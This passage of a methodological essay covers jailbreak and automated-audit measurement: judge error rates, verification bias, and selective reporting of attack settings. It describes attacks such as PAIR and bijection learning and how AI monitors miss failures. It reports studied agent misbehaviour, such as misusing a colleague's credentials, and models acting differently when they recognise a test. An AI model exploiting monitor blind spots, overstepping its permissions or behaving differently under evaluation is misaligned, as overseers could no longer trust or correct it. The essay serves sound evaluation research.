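In this example, the formula gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), which is 5% again. Epidemiologists have used this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. The denominator, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

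If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two methods, the difference between their measured ASRs is *J* times the true difference. With a *J* of 0.8, a true gap of ten percentage points is measured as eight. Equal error rates can therefore make the difference between methods look smaller, but they cannot reverse it.

#### Many attempts collect false successes

The formula applies to single responses. If a goal counts as achieved when any of *K* responses passes, the judge has *K* chances to make a mistake. If its mistakes are independent, the probability that it wrongly accepts at least one of *K* failures is 1 − (1 − FPR)ᴷ. With an FPR of 2% and 50 responses per goal, a method that never worked would have an ASR of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. With 392 responses per goal, as in Generation Exploitation, its ASR would be almost 100%. Keeping its ASR below 5% with 50 responses per goal would require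 an FPR of at most about 0.1%.

Real judges probably do somewhat better than this, because their mistakes are not independent. A judge that labels one refusal correctly will usually do the same for 49 more in nearly the same words, so its mistakes will cluster on certain goals. The comparison between methods is still biased. If one method gets one response per goal and another gets 50, the judge's mistakes can raise the first ASR by up to 2 percentage points and the second by up to 64, even with the same error rate per response.

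### What people find when they check the judge

Published estimates of judge accuracy vary widely. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks on frontier models for the research organisation FAR.AI. Their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, scored each response on compliance, relevance to the request and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contained. A response had to pass on all three to count as a success. The judge agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses. It wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real successes. A judge like this is more likely to understate a success rate than to overstate it, unless real successes are rare or the method makes many attempts.

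The judge in the MLCommons benchmark tended toward the opposite error, flagging safe responses as unsafe. Maple and colleagues found that it flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. They had deliberately chosen a judge that rarely misses unsafe responses, which led to more false alarms.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the most pessimistic of these studies, found that four specialised safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average. It tested them on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, drawn from a set with 6,642 human labels that covered five attack methods and four open-weight models.

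That result makes the judges look worse than they would on a full set of responses. To save money, the researchers had people label only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already accepted, which removed most of the plain refusals. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are refusals that any judge recognises, and a judge is right about half of the other 100. It is right 95% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on the hard cases. This is verification bias again, since one judge's verdict decided which responses people checked. For the same reason, the labels can't be used to estimate how many real successes the StrongREJECT judge missed. But an attack's success rate depends on the hard cases, so the finding still matters for anyone who counts accepted responses without reading them.

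### Errors that differ between models and methods

A comparison can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. On the first model, it accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures, so the expected ASR is 46%. On the second, it accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, so the expected ASR is 60%. The second model looks much less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it.

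Judges' error rates can vary by target model and by subject. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer as compliance, but rarely made such errors on other models. Timm and colleagues' judge misclassified 7.6% of failures as successes on chemical weapons, but under 3% in every other domain. It missed 33% of real successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity.

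Attacks can also change the style of a response, which affects judges' verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses in other styles while keeping their meaning. A storytelling style raised the share of harmful responses that the HarmBench judge missed by 24 percentage points, and raised it by 20 and 12 points for two other judges. A judge with this weakness would understate the success of DeepInception, which asks for a story, and this could be why the classifier gave it 0%. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that adding a single sentence to a response, without changing its content, reversed 8–20% of particular judges' verdicts. One widely deployed safety model was immune, so the weakness is avoidable. The paper recommends restyling the responses, scoring them again and publishing the share of verdicts that change.

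Even the wording of the judge's instructions can change the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and gave it twelve sets of instructions that were worded differently but defined harm the same way. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The safest and least safe of the six models kept their ranks, but several in the middle changed order. Most of the variation came from copyright, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful.

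Agreeing on one standard judge would not fix this, because any judge will favour some methods over others. When Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.27 million responses, the success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, including models derived from the same original. Because of this bias, Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to report the judge's error rates separately for each target model and each method.

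### When the judge also guides the attack

Many attacks use a judge to decide whether to keep searching or to pick the best of many responses. If the same judge also assigns the final score, the attack has already selected for responses that this judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Medical researchers call a similar problem *incorporation bias*, in which the test under study is part of the reference standard used to evaluate it.

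Suppose an attack collects 100 responses to a goal, none of them harmful, and the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If the same judge picks the response it rates most harmful and then scores it, the goal has an 87% chance of counting as achieved. If a different judge with the same error rate but independent errors scores the chosen response, the chance is 2%. Two AI judges with similar training will share some weaknesses, so in practice the chance would be between 2% and 87%.

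*A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes two ways an attack can benefit from a judge's errors. Best-of-N produces up to 10,000 responses per request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful, so it also collects false positives. GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG, uses the judge's scores to improve its string of characters, which can optimize the string for high scores instead of harmful responses. The study found that Best-of-N benefited disproportionately from judge errors, though neither attack was designed to exploit them.

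In the October study, Qwen3 30B was the final judge, but it had also guided PAIR's search and written the persuasive prompts. PAIR ranked only sixth out of eight by Qwen3's scores, so it shows no obvious sign of having benefited. The persuasive prompts ranked first. On Vicuna, Qwen3 gave their selected responses full marks for all 50 requests, whereas the classifier accepted only nine. The attack may really have worked that well, since Vicuna is an old and weakly protected model, but without independent labels nobody can rule out that Qwen3 scored the answers to its own prompts too highly.

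An attack may use a judge, but a different judge, or preferably people, should give the final score. If both judges use the same model, the paper should report this.

### Why correcting the rate can fail

A team can correct for all these errors by measuring TPR and FPR on some labelled responses and putting them into the correction formula, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on those responses as on the ones the team wants to correct.

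The MLCommons benchmark shows what happens otherwise. If its judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses across the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would get a reported unsafe-response rate of about 37.9%. The benchmark's average rate under attack was only 18.65%. Putting that into the formula gives (18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9), or a true rate of −42%, which is impossible. So the error rates from the labelled responses cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole. The labelled responses came from 15 requests, 12 models and ten attacks, and were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's own responses. Maple and colleagues did not use the error rates to correct their results, and they warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

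*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the problem for comparisons between models, using exam questions rather than jailbreaks. Because labels are expensive, researchers may want to measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, this distorts the comparison by an amount proportional to 1/*J*, so the same mismatch causes a larger distortion when the judge is weaker. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, the reused error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler advises researchers to report *J* for each model, and to distrust corrected figures if *J* is low or differs much between models.

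An alternative called PPI++ starts with the share of successes in a human-labelled sample of the model's own responses, then adjusts it according to how far the judge's success rate on all responses differs from its rate on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained more reliable than the inversion when the judge was weak. But it needs new labels for every model, and Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased if the labelled responses come from a different mix than the rest.

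### Which responses to label, and how many

If an ASR counts each goal once, people can often check every success. A study with 100 goals has at most 100 successes to read for each method and model. If a response turns out to be a false success, the team should check any other responses to that goal that the judge accepted, because one of them may be a real success. The team should check the baseline and the competing methods in the same way. Otherwise, it will remove false successes from only some of the ASRs.

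A study that reports a rate over thousands of responses has to check a sample of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision (also called positive predictive value). In the example where a true 5% reads as 14%, about 32% of the accepted responses are real successes, and 14% × 32% gives 4.5%. The missing half a percentage point consists of real successes that the judge rejected. To include them, people must label some rejected responses too. The corrected rate is then the share of responses the judge accepted times the fraction of those that are real successes, plus the share it rejected times the fraction of those that are real successes.

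How the team chooses the responses matters as much as how many it labels. Here are approximate margins of error for the same example with 500 human labels, assuming many thousands of independent responses:

| Responses that people label | Use of the labels | 95% margin around the true 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real successes and 400 real failures | Estimate TPR and FPR, then invert the judge's rate | ±3.5 points |
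| 500 at random | Count the successes and ignore the judge | ±1.9 points |
| 250 accepted and 250 rejected by the judge | Add the two products | ±1.1 points |

When real successes are rare, ignoring the judge can work better than correcting it. The last margin is rough, because people would probably find only one or two real successes among the 250 rejected responses. If a team uses the inversion at a low success rate, it should use most of its labels on failures. With 100 failures instead of 400, the margin would double to about seven points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the early error rates to divide the rest.

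Labelling equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses is efficient, but the team must then weight the results by how common each group is. In the example, people would find about 170 failures among the 250 accepted responses and 248 among the 250 rejected ones. Without weighting, the judge would seem to accept 41% of failures, when it really accepts 10%. Timm and colleagues chose 400 of their 600 responses in this balanced way and calculated their error rates from all 600 together. If the judge accepted fewer than half of all responses from the two models, its actual false positive rate is probably below the published 2.3%, and it probably misses more than the published 23.6% of successes.

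Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that anyone who introduces a new attack or defence should check about 100 responses by hand. A sample of that size can expose a bad judge. If 90 of 100 accepted responses are real successes, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's precision runs from 82% to 95%. But the sample is too small to show that a judge is safe to use with many attempts per goal. If people read 100 failures and the judge accepted none of them, its false positive rate could still be 3%, which over 50 independent responses would make 78% of goals look achieved. A team that makes many attempts per goal should therefore read the final successes by hand. The labelled responses should also come from as many different goals as possible, because a judge's errors tend to cluster among similar responses.

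Labellers need a written definition of success. Timm and colleagues required a success to give concrete, usable guidance on the original request, and told labellers to judge the content of the whole response, not disclaimers or a cooperative opening. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers also counted partial compliance and, if the model was evidently trying to help, instructions that would fail in practice. Both definitions are reasonable, but a judge that looks accurate by one may look inaccurate by the other. Neither team checked whether the instructions would work.

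Labellers should not know which method produced a response or what the judge decided, because either could sway them. At least two people should label part of the sample independently. Timm and colleagues did this for 20% of theirs and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then had people recheck every response on which the judge and the human label disagreed, without showing them the earlier verdicts. This corrects some human mistakes, but it can only raise the judge's measured accuracy, because nobody rechecks cases where the judge and the human made the same mistake. Rechecking a random selection of the agreements would show how common these shared mistakes are.

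### Harmless requests

Even a perfect judge of compliance would report false successes if the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in Junjie Chu and colleagues' set of 160 requests, such as the one about adult dating apps. The set has ten requests for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies restrict. The requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B when sent once without a jailbreak. In categories such as adult content, some models answered 80–94% of the requests.

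A high baseline rate is a reason to read the requests that succeeded, since they may be harmless or the model may just be unsafe. It also limits what the attack success rate (ASR) can show about the attack. If 50 of 100 requests succeed when asked plainly and 60 succeed with a jailbreak, the jailbreak may have added only ten successes.

The MLCommons benchmark builds this comparison into its design. Maple and colleagues chose 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm, and two people selected them from a larger pool, looking for a clear harmful purpose. They sent every request to every model both plainly and in the form of an attack, and the same judge scored both. They call the increase in unsafe responses the *resilience gap*:

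| Kind of harm | Unsafe responses to plain requests | Unsafe responses under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Comparison with the baselines shows that the attacks account for nearly all of the unsafe responses about violent crime and apparently none of those about sexual content. A paper that reported only the rates of unsafe responses under attack would suggest that the attacks work about equally well on all four kinds of harm, because those rates are similar.

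Part of the gap comes from the judge, though, if it makes more false alarms on the odd-looking responses that attacks produce. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that such responses are harder to assess, and they excluded one of their twelve attacks because the judge could not handle it.

A team can also screen its requests before the experiment. Timm and colleagues had two subject experts rate each of 180 requests, half of their total, on whether it made scientific sense, whether an answer would do harm beyond its ordinary uses, and whether someone could reword it innocently without changing its substance. "How to get a gun to shoot a crowd at a public event" fails the last test because removing the stated intention leaves only a question about getting a gun. The experts agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures have industrial and educational uses. For those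 requests, the team also relied on a baseline test, in which the models refused almost all of them when asked plainly.

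## Checking the results reported as clean

People who read only the reported successes can discard the false ones, but they cannot find the failures the method missed, which are among the results reported as clean. In an automated audit, a judge scores the transcript of each conversation with the target model and flags those that score above a threshold. People then read the flagged transcripts, discard the false alarms and report the rest. Every failure they confirm is one the judge flagged, so the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 100%, however many failures it missed.

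Anthropic describes this sequence for Petri, its open-source auditor. Reading only the flagged transcripts is an efficient way to find problems, but an alignment assessment also depends on the unflagged ones. Anthropic says Petri has been part of that assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Medical researchers call it *partial verification* when only some cases receive the reference standard. In *differential verification*, people check every case but use a better standard for some than for others. A red team does this if two experts study each flagged transcript in full while one person skims the rest. The skimmer misses subtle failures, which then count as correctly reported clean, so sensitivity and specificity both look too high.

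Pavlou and colleagues give an example from a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had an angiogram, the reference standard. For the other 74, the researchers took a year without signs of a clot as evidence that there had been none. The negative predictive value was 91% with the angiograms alone and 96% with the other patients included. The researchers concluded that the true value lay in between.

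### How 91% became 57%

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented example of partial verification. Doctors screen 500 people for cancer with a scan and offer a biopsy mainly to those whose scans look abnormal:

| Scan | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
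|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

The biopsies found 55 cancers, 50 of them in people with abnormal scans, for an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But the doctors biopsied three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones, so each cancer found after a normal scan represents ten. Scaling up both groups gives about 117 cancers, of which the scan detected 67, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

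Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. Let *F* be the number of flagged cases multiplied by the share of checked flagged cases that are bad, and let *M* be the same product for unflagged cases. Then

corrected sensitivity = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The correction can be just as large with real patients. In a study of heart scans that Pavlou and colleagues cite, the correction lowered sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised specificity from 13% to 67%. The bias was also common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites two reviews that found it, one in 26% of 145 studies from the late 1970s and the other in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

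Partial verification does not change the diagnostic odds ratio, however. In the cancer example, the ratio is 14 before and after correction, because the errors in sensitivity and specificity cancel out. This may be why the analysis of 184 medical studies found no average effect of partial verification on the ratio. The same analysis found that differential verification roughly doubled the ratio.

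#### What the correction assumes

The correction works only if nothing except the test result influenced who was checked. Doctors often violate this condition by ordering a biopsy after a normal scan because the patient has worrying symptoms. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that the predictive values, which the correction relies on, are then wrong too.

Readers of transcripts can break the rule in the same way. Suppose a judge flags 60 real failures and leaves 900 transcripts unflagged. A researcher opens 90 of the 900 because they look strange, and finds nine failures. The other 810 contain nine more. The judge missed 18 failures, so its sensitivity is 77%. Applying the correction would extend the 10% failure rate in the strange transcripts to all 900, giving an estimate of 90 misses and a sensitivity of 40%. If the researcher had opened the shortest transcripts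 instead, the sensitivity estimate might have been too high.

### The correction applied to an audit

Suppose an audit produces 1,000 transcripts. The judge flags 100, and human reviewers read all 100 and confirm 60 as failures. The reviewers also read a random 90 of the 900 unflagged transcripts and find three failures.

The team read a tenth of the unflagged transcripts and found three failures, which implies about 30 among all the unflagged transcripts. The judge therefore flagged 60 of about 90 failures, a sensitivity of about 67%. Adding only the three new failures to the total would give 60 out of 63, or 95%. Without the extra reading, the sensitivity would seem to be 60 out of 60, or 100%.

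The result depends heavily on how many failures the readers happen to find:

| Failures among the 90 | Estimated misses among the 900 | Corrected sensitivity | Upper 95% limit on misses | Sensitivity at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 67% | About 76 | 44% |
| 1 | 10 | 86% | About 46 | 56% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | About 30 | 67% |

If the readers find no failures, the formula again gives 100%. But even if the judge had missed 30 failures, a random sample of 90 would contain none of them about 4% of the time. A team that finds none in 90 therefore cannot rule out 67%, the figure it would have reported after finding three.

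The limits also assume that readers notice every failure in the results they check. If readers notice only 80% of failures, finding none in 90 results is still consistent with up to about 37 missed failures overall.

#### Why rare failures make it fragile

A good judge misses few failures, so a sample of the transcripts it didn't flag contains very few failures or none. The estimate then depends on one or two transcripts, each of which represents many that weren't sampled. In Cronin and Vickers's cancer example, finding one missed cancer by biopsy instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also re-examined a real study of a self-administered test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on 435 women, 122 of whom had the reference examination. A single missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

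The usual ways of calculating a confidence interval don't solve the problem. Bootstrapping, for example, repeatedly resamples the observed data to see how much the estimate varies. If the data contain no missed cases, no resample will contain any either, so every estimate will be 100%. In Cronin and Vickers's simulations of 5,000 people, 10% of whom received the reference test, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 77% of the time. The corrected estimates were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 people who all received the reference test.

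The correction is much more stable when the sample contains many missed cases. The heart-scan study had 32, and Cronin and Vickers calculate that finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed its 65% sensitivity by only three percentage points. An audit team usually can't count on finding 32 misses. In the worked example, the team would have to read about 310 of the 900 unflagged transcripts, and find no failures, to show that the judge had caught at least 90% of all failures.

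### How recent tools check their unflagged output

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, show how much the correction can matter for AI. They built scanners, which are AI judges that read transcripts of agents at work, to look for four kinds of flaw in the tests the agents were taking. People then read samples of both flagged and unflagged transcripts, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark, and the researchers weighted the results by how many transcripts each one stood for. These are the results for the scanners that used GPT-5.4:

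| Flaw in the benchmark | Confirmed cases that the scanner flagged | Uncorrected sensitivity | Corrected sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can see the answer | 52 of 62 | 84% | 70% | 58–84% |
| The required answer format is unclear | 14 of 20 | 70% | 25% | 13–51% |
| The agent can pass by guessing | 18 of 19 | 95% | 93% | 80–100% |
| The agent's tools do not work | 9 of 10 | 90% | 74% | 42–100% |

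The scanner for unclear formats seemed to catch most cases but probably missed three quarters of them. The intervals are wide because the samples contained few confirmed flaws. Mohl and colleagues had aimed for about 100 of each kind, which would require reading about 1,000 random transcripts if a tenth of them had the flaw.

Even the corrected figures may be too high, because the people checking the transcripts could see the scanners' output, which may have swayed them. Pavlou and colleagues call this *diagnostic review bias*.

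*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) avoided this bias. Its auditor takes over a real coding session partway through and steers it towards a situation in which the agent might exceed its instructions, for instance by using a colleague's credentials. Each of three judges looked for one such behaviour. For each judge, a person read four flagged audits, three unflagged ones and three borderline ones, without seeing the verdicts. After weighting, all three judges had a sensitivity of 100%. But when a check of three unflagged audits finds no misses, the miss rate among all unflagged audits could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Even if all three borderline audits were unflagged too, the limit would be 39%. Lim and Neo do not claim a tight bound on the error.

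*SynChain* (2026), which introduces an attack on AI agents that operate computers, used a larger blind check. Human readers reviewed 100 records, chosen at random regardless of outcome, and found four false successes and no missed ones. The published agreement statistics imply that either 32 or 64 of the records were real successes. If there were 32, the judge's sensitivity could still be as low as about 91%, but the check is much stronger evidence than three unflagged audits.

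Other tools report checks that cannot give a miss rate. To test the judge in Bloom, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and found a correlation of 0.86 between its scores and theirs, which shows that the judge ranks transcripts much as people do. However, the transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so each behaviour had only three or four. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three AI judges scored each of 362 transcripts per target model. People read some transcripts to learn why one behaviour had become less common, but the post reports no random sample of the low-scoring ones. Disagreements between the judges could reveal some misses, but not the failures that all three overlooked.

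### Ways to find the missed failures

The simplest remedy is to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, chosen by a computer so that readers cannot favour the short or interesting ones. Mohl and colleagues calculate that finding no failures in 59 transcripts is enough to rule out a failure rate of 5% if the reader misses nothing, but that a reader who misses half the failures needs 119. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 transcripts even if the reader misses nothing. An agent's transcript can be extremely long, so the reading may take weeks. Doctors have a stronger reason than red teams to avoid the equivalent check, because performing biopsies on people with no sign of disease risks harming them, not just losing time.

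If an audit flags whole models rather than transcripts, checking an unflagged model means investigating it again with better tools or more access. Few teams would have the resources to do that for more than a handful of models. Even if ten unflagged models all proved sound, up to 26% of unflagged models could still be flawed.

A team can estimate the number of missed failures more precisely, without reading more transcripts, by concentrating on those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 100 of the 900 unflagged transcripts are near it and contain 24 failures, while the other 800 contain six. A random sample of 90 estimates the total of 30 with a standard error of about 16. Reading 45 from each group, and weighting the results by group size, reduces this to about 11. The gain depends on the missed failures scoring near the threshold. If the judge gives them the lowest score instead,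 half the reading goes to transcripts that contain few failures. Each failure found among the low-scoring transcripts would also count as about 18, so the estimate would remain unstable.

A team can avoid searching for rare cases by seeding the batch with unmarked transcripts of known failures and counting how many the judge flags. If it flags 45 of 50, its sensitivity to failures of that kind is 90%, with a 95% interval of 78% to 97%. Seeded failures take work to make and, as with model organisms, may be easier to spot than natural ones. Mohl and colleagues ran into this while developing their scanners. When they gave agents access to the correct answers, the agents often ignored them and did the task honestly, which left little for a scanner to find. When they told agents to reveal that they had the answers, the scanners nearly always noticed, but these cases were much less realistic. The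 researchers therefore used synthetic flaws only during development and left them out of the final accuracy figures.

A second method can find failures that the judge missed and give a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose it finds 40 failures in the same 1,000 transcripts, and the judge had flagged 30 of them. If the two methods miss failures independently, the judge's sensitivity is about 75%. If both tend to miss the same subtle failures, the true figure is lower.

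Mohl and colleagues tried combining scanners. For unclear answer formats, the GPT-5.4 scanner had a sensitivity of 25% and the Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner 45%, but together they reached 61%. The combination also raised more false alarms, as its specificity was 87%, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4 alone. Methods that differ more may complement each other better. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a flaw that human experts missed but five AI models all caught, in which the reference solution discarded two samples that the instructions never mentioned. When several methods decide which cases people read, the Begg and Greenes correction needs a separate rate for each combination of results, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains for three screening tests.

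### When the transcript really is clean

Reading more transcripts catches failures that the judge missed, but not flaws that the auditor never brought out. In some of Lim and Neo's audits, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credentials, so it had no chance to misuse them. Gupta and colleagues found that the choice of auditor can also keep a flaw from appearing. Several auditors separated a model with steadily growing enthusiasm from an unaltered one by about six points on a ten-point scale, but GPT-5 separated them by only one. Even a perfect judge would have passed most of GPT-5's transcripts. Teams should therefore report how many audits gave the model a real opportunity to misbehave, and test both the auditor and the judge on models with known flaws.

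A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, in which case even reading every transcript would not reveal how it behaves in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic to reduce the problem, and the rate at which Claude models mentioned a test fell by a median of 47.3%. But the changes also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some target models overlooked them. Starting from real sessions seems to help. A model wondered whether it was being tested in five of Lim and Neo's 900 audits, compared with one of 100 real sessions. These counts include only suspicions that a model put into words, so they cannot rule out silent recognition. How much recognition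 changes behaviour is also uncertain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls recognition the blind spot of any behavioural instrument, but cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

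## Reporting every configuration, run and failure

A team that has checked both its successes and its clean results can still report a misleading success rate by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it tries 20 versions of an attack on six models, runs the most promising version three times, and reports only the best run on the three models where the attack worked. Every number in the paper may be correct, but other people who try the attack will probably get lower rates, and they won't know that it failed on the other three models.

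This team has selected a setting, a run and a set of models. A further selection happens when teams with disappointing results publish nothing.

| What people publish | What they leave out | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| The best setting of a method | Settings that scored lower | Oddly specific settings with no explanation, and a lower rate on new goals |
| The best run | Repeats of the same setting that scored lower | One run with no measure of spread, and lower rates on average in reruns |
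| The models on which the method worked | Models on which it failed | Target models that change between experiments without a stated rule |
| The studies with good results | Studies with poor results | Higher rates in small studies than in large ones, and registered studies with no paper |

All of these traces can have innocent causes, so they are grounds for asking questions, not proof.

### The best of 20 settings

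Suppose a method has 20 equally good settings, each of which would achieve 50% of all goals of a certain kind. A team tests each setting on 50 goals of its own. The standard error of each score is about 7 percentage points, so some settings will score well above 50% by luck. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the expected best score is

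50% + 1.87 × 7.07 points ≈ 63%

About half the time, the best setting will score 64% or more. The excess grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of goals. These are the expected best scores when every setting's true rate is 50%:

| Settings tried | 50 goals each | 200 goals each | 500 goals each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 54% | 53% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% | 54% |
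| 100 | 68% | 59% | 56% |

The team can remove the excess by choosing the setting on one set of goals and scoring it on another. The held-out goals had no influence on the choice, so if all the settings have a true rate of 50%, the expected score on those goals is also 50%. If some settings are better than others, the real advantage remains. For example, if the true rates varied around 50% with a standard deviation of five points, the best of 20 settings would score about 66% during the search and about 55% on held-out goals, so five points of the apparent 16-point gain would be real and 11 would be luck. A held-out set works only once, because if the team adjusts the setting after seeing the 55% and tests it on the same goals again, those goals have become part of the search.

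Most teams try all their settings on the same goals, so an easy batch raises every score and doesn't help one setting beat another. If the correlation between the settings' scores is ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which is zero when every setting succeeds on exactly the same goals. The expected best score is 59% instead of 63% with a correlation of 0.5, and 54% with a correlation of 0.9.

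But this assumes the team fixed its 20 settings in advance. A researcher who reads the failures on 50 goals and rewrites the prompt to fix them can fit those goals much more closely than one who picks a setting from a list. Testing on held-out goals also keeps this closer fit from inflating the reported success rate.

### How much the setting matters

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how widely success rates vary between settings of the same attack. They started with PAIR, whose inventors released three templates for instructing the model that revises the prompt. A team has to choose one. These are the shares of 100 HarmBench requests that succeeded within three rounds:

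| Template | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 55% | 64% |
| Authority endorsement | 69% | 75% |
| At least one of the three | 88% | 93% |

The paper proposes two measures to accompany the best rate. The *variant sensitivity measure* (VSM) is the gap between the best rate and the mean rate, as a share of the best:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

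VSM is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. *Union coverage* is the share of goals that at least one setting achieved. For PAIR, VSM was 0.425 and union coverage was 88% on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.312 and 93% on Qwen3-0.6B.

These VSMs make the choice of template look more important than it was. The mean covers nine settings, because the researchers combined each template with one, two and three rounds of revision, and stopping after one round lowers the success rate. Among the three-round settings, VSM would be 0.145 on Mistral-7B and 0.111 on Qwen3-0.6B, so most of the measured sensitivity comes from the number of rounds. A team could also lower its VSM by leaving out weak settings, or raise it by adding absurd ones. The measure means little without the list of settings and the success rate for each, which the paper also asks researchers to publish.

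Union coverage can only rise as a team tries more settings, so a report needs to give the number of settings and the number of responses per goal alongside it. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that the templates complement each other, but three templates also give the attack three chances at every goal. If the templates had succeeded independently, together they would have achieved about 93% of goals on Mistral-7B and 96% on Qwen3-0.6B, which is more than they did. A useful control would be to run the best template three times and count the goals it achieves at least once.

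The second attack they studied, bijection learning, teaches the target model a code through examples and then sends the harmful request in that code. They tried 36 settings, combining six levels of scrambling with six numbers of examples:

| Target model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
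| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The results for individual settings show that, on all three models, the best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was not in code. Among the settings that did scramble letters, the highest rates were 28%, 4% and 8%. The code apparently made the attack worse on these small models, but a reader who saw only "bijection learning, 81%" would credit the code for the attack's success.

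Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept that the best rate correctly describes the strongest single setting. That rate is relevant if attackers will use that setting, but an attacker facing an unfamiliar model doesn't know which one it is. The mean is closer to what the attacker would get by picking a setting blindly, the best rate is what they could get after a search, and union coverage is what they could get by trying every setting.

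None of this shows that researchers select their best settings for publication. The closest evidence for that comes from medicine. An abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* examines a depression questionnaire that can use various cut-off scores. Of 13 studies whose full data the researchers obtained, 11 had published the questionnaire's accuracy at the standard cut-off of 10, but only three to six had done so at any other cut-off. The published results and the full data gave similar sensitivities at the standard cut-off but differed by 5–15% at the others. The researchers also found that study authors tended to report cut-offs near the one that worked best in their own sample.

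### Weakly tuned baselines

Picking the best-scoring setting distorts a comparison most when a team does it for only one of the methods. If a team tries 20 settings of its own method, each on a separate set of 50 goals, and runs an older method once at its default settings, its own method's best score will be 13 points higher on average even if the two methods are equally good.

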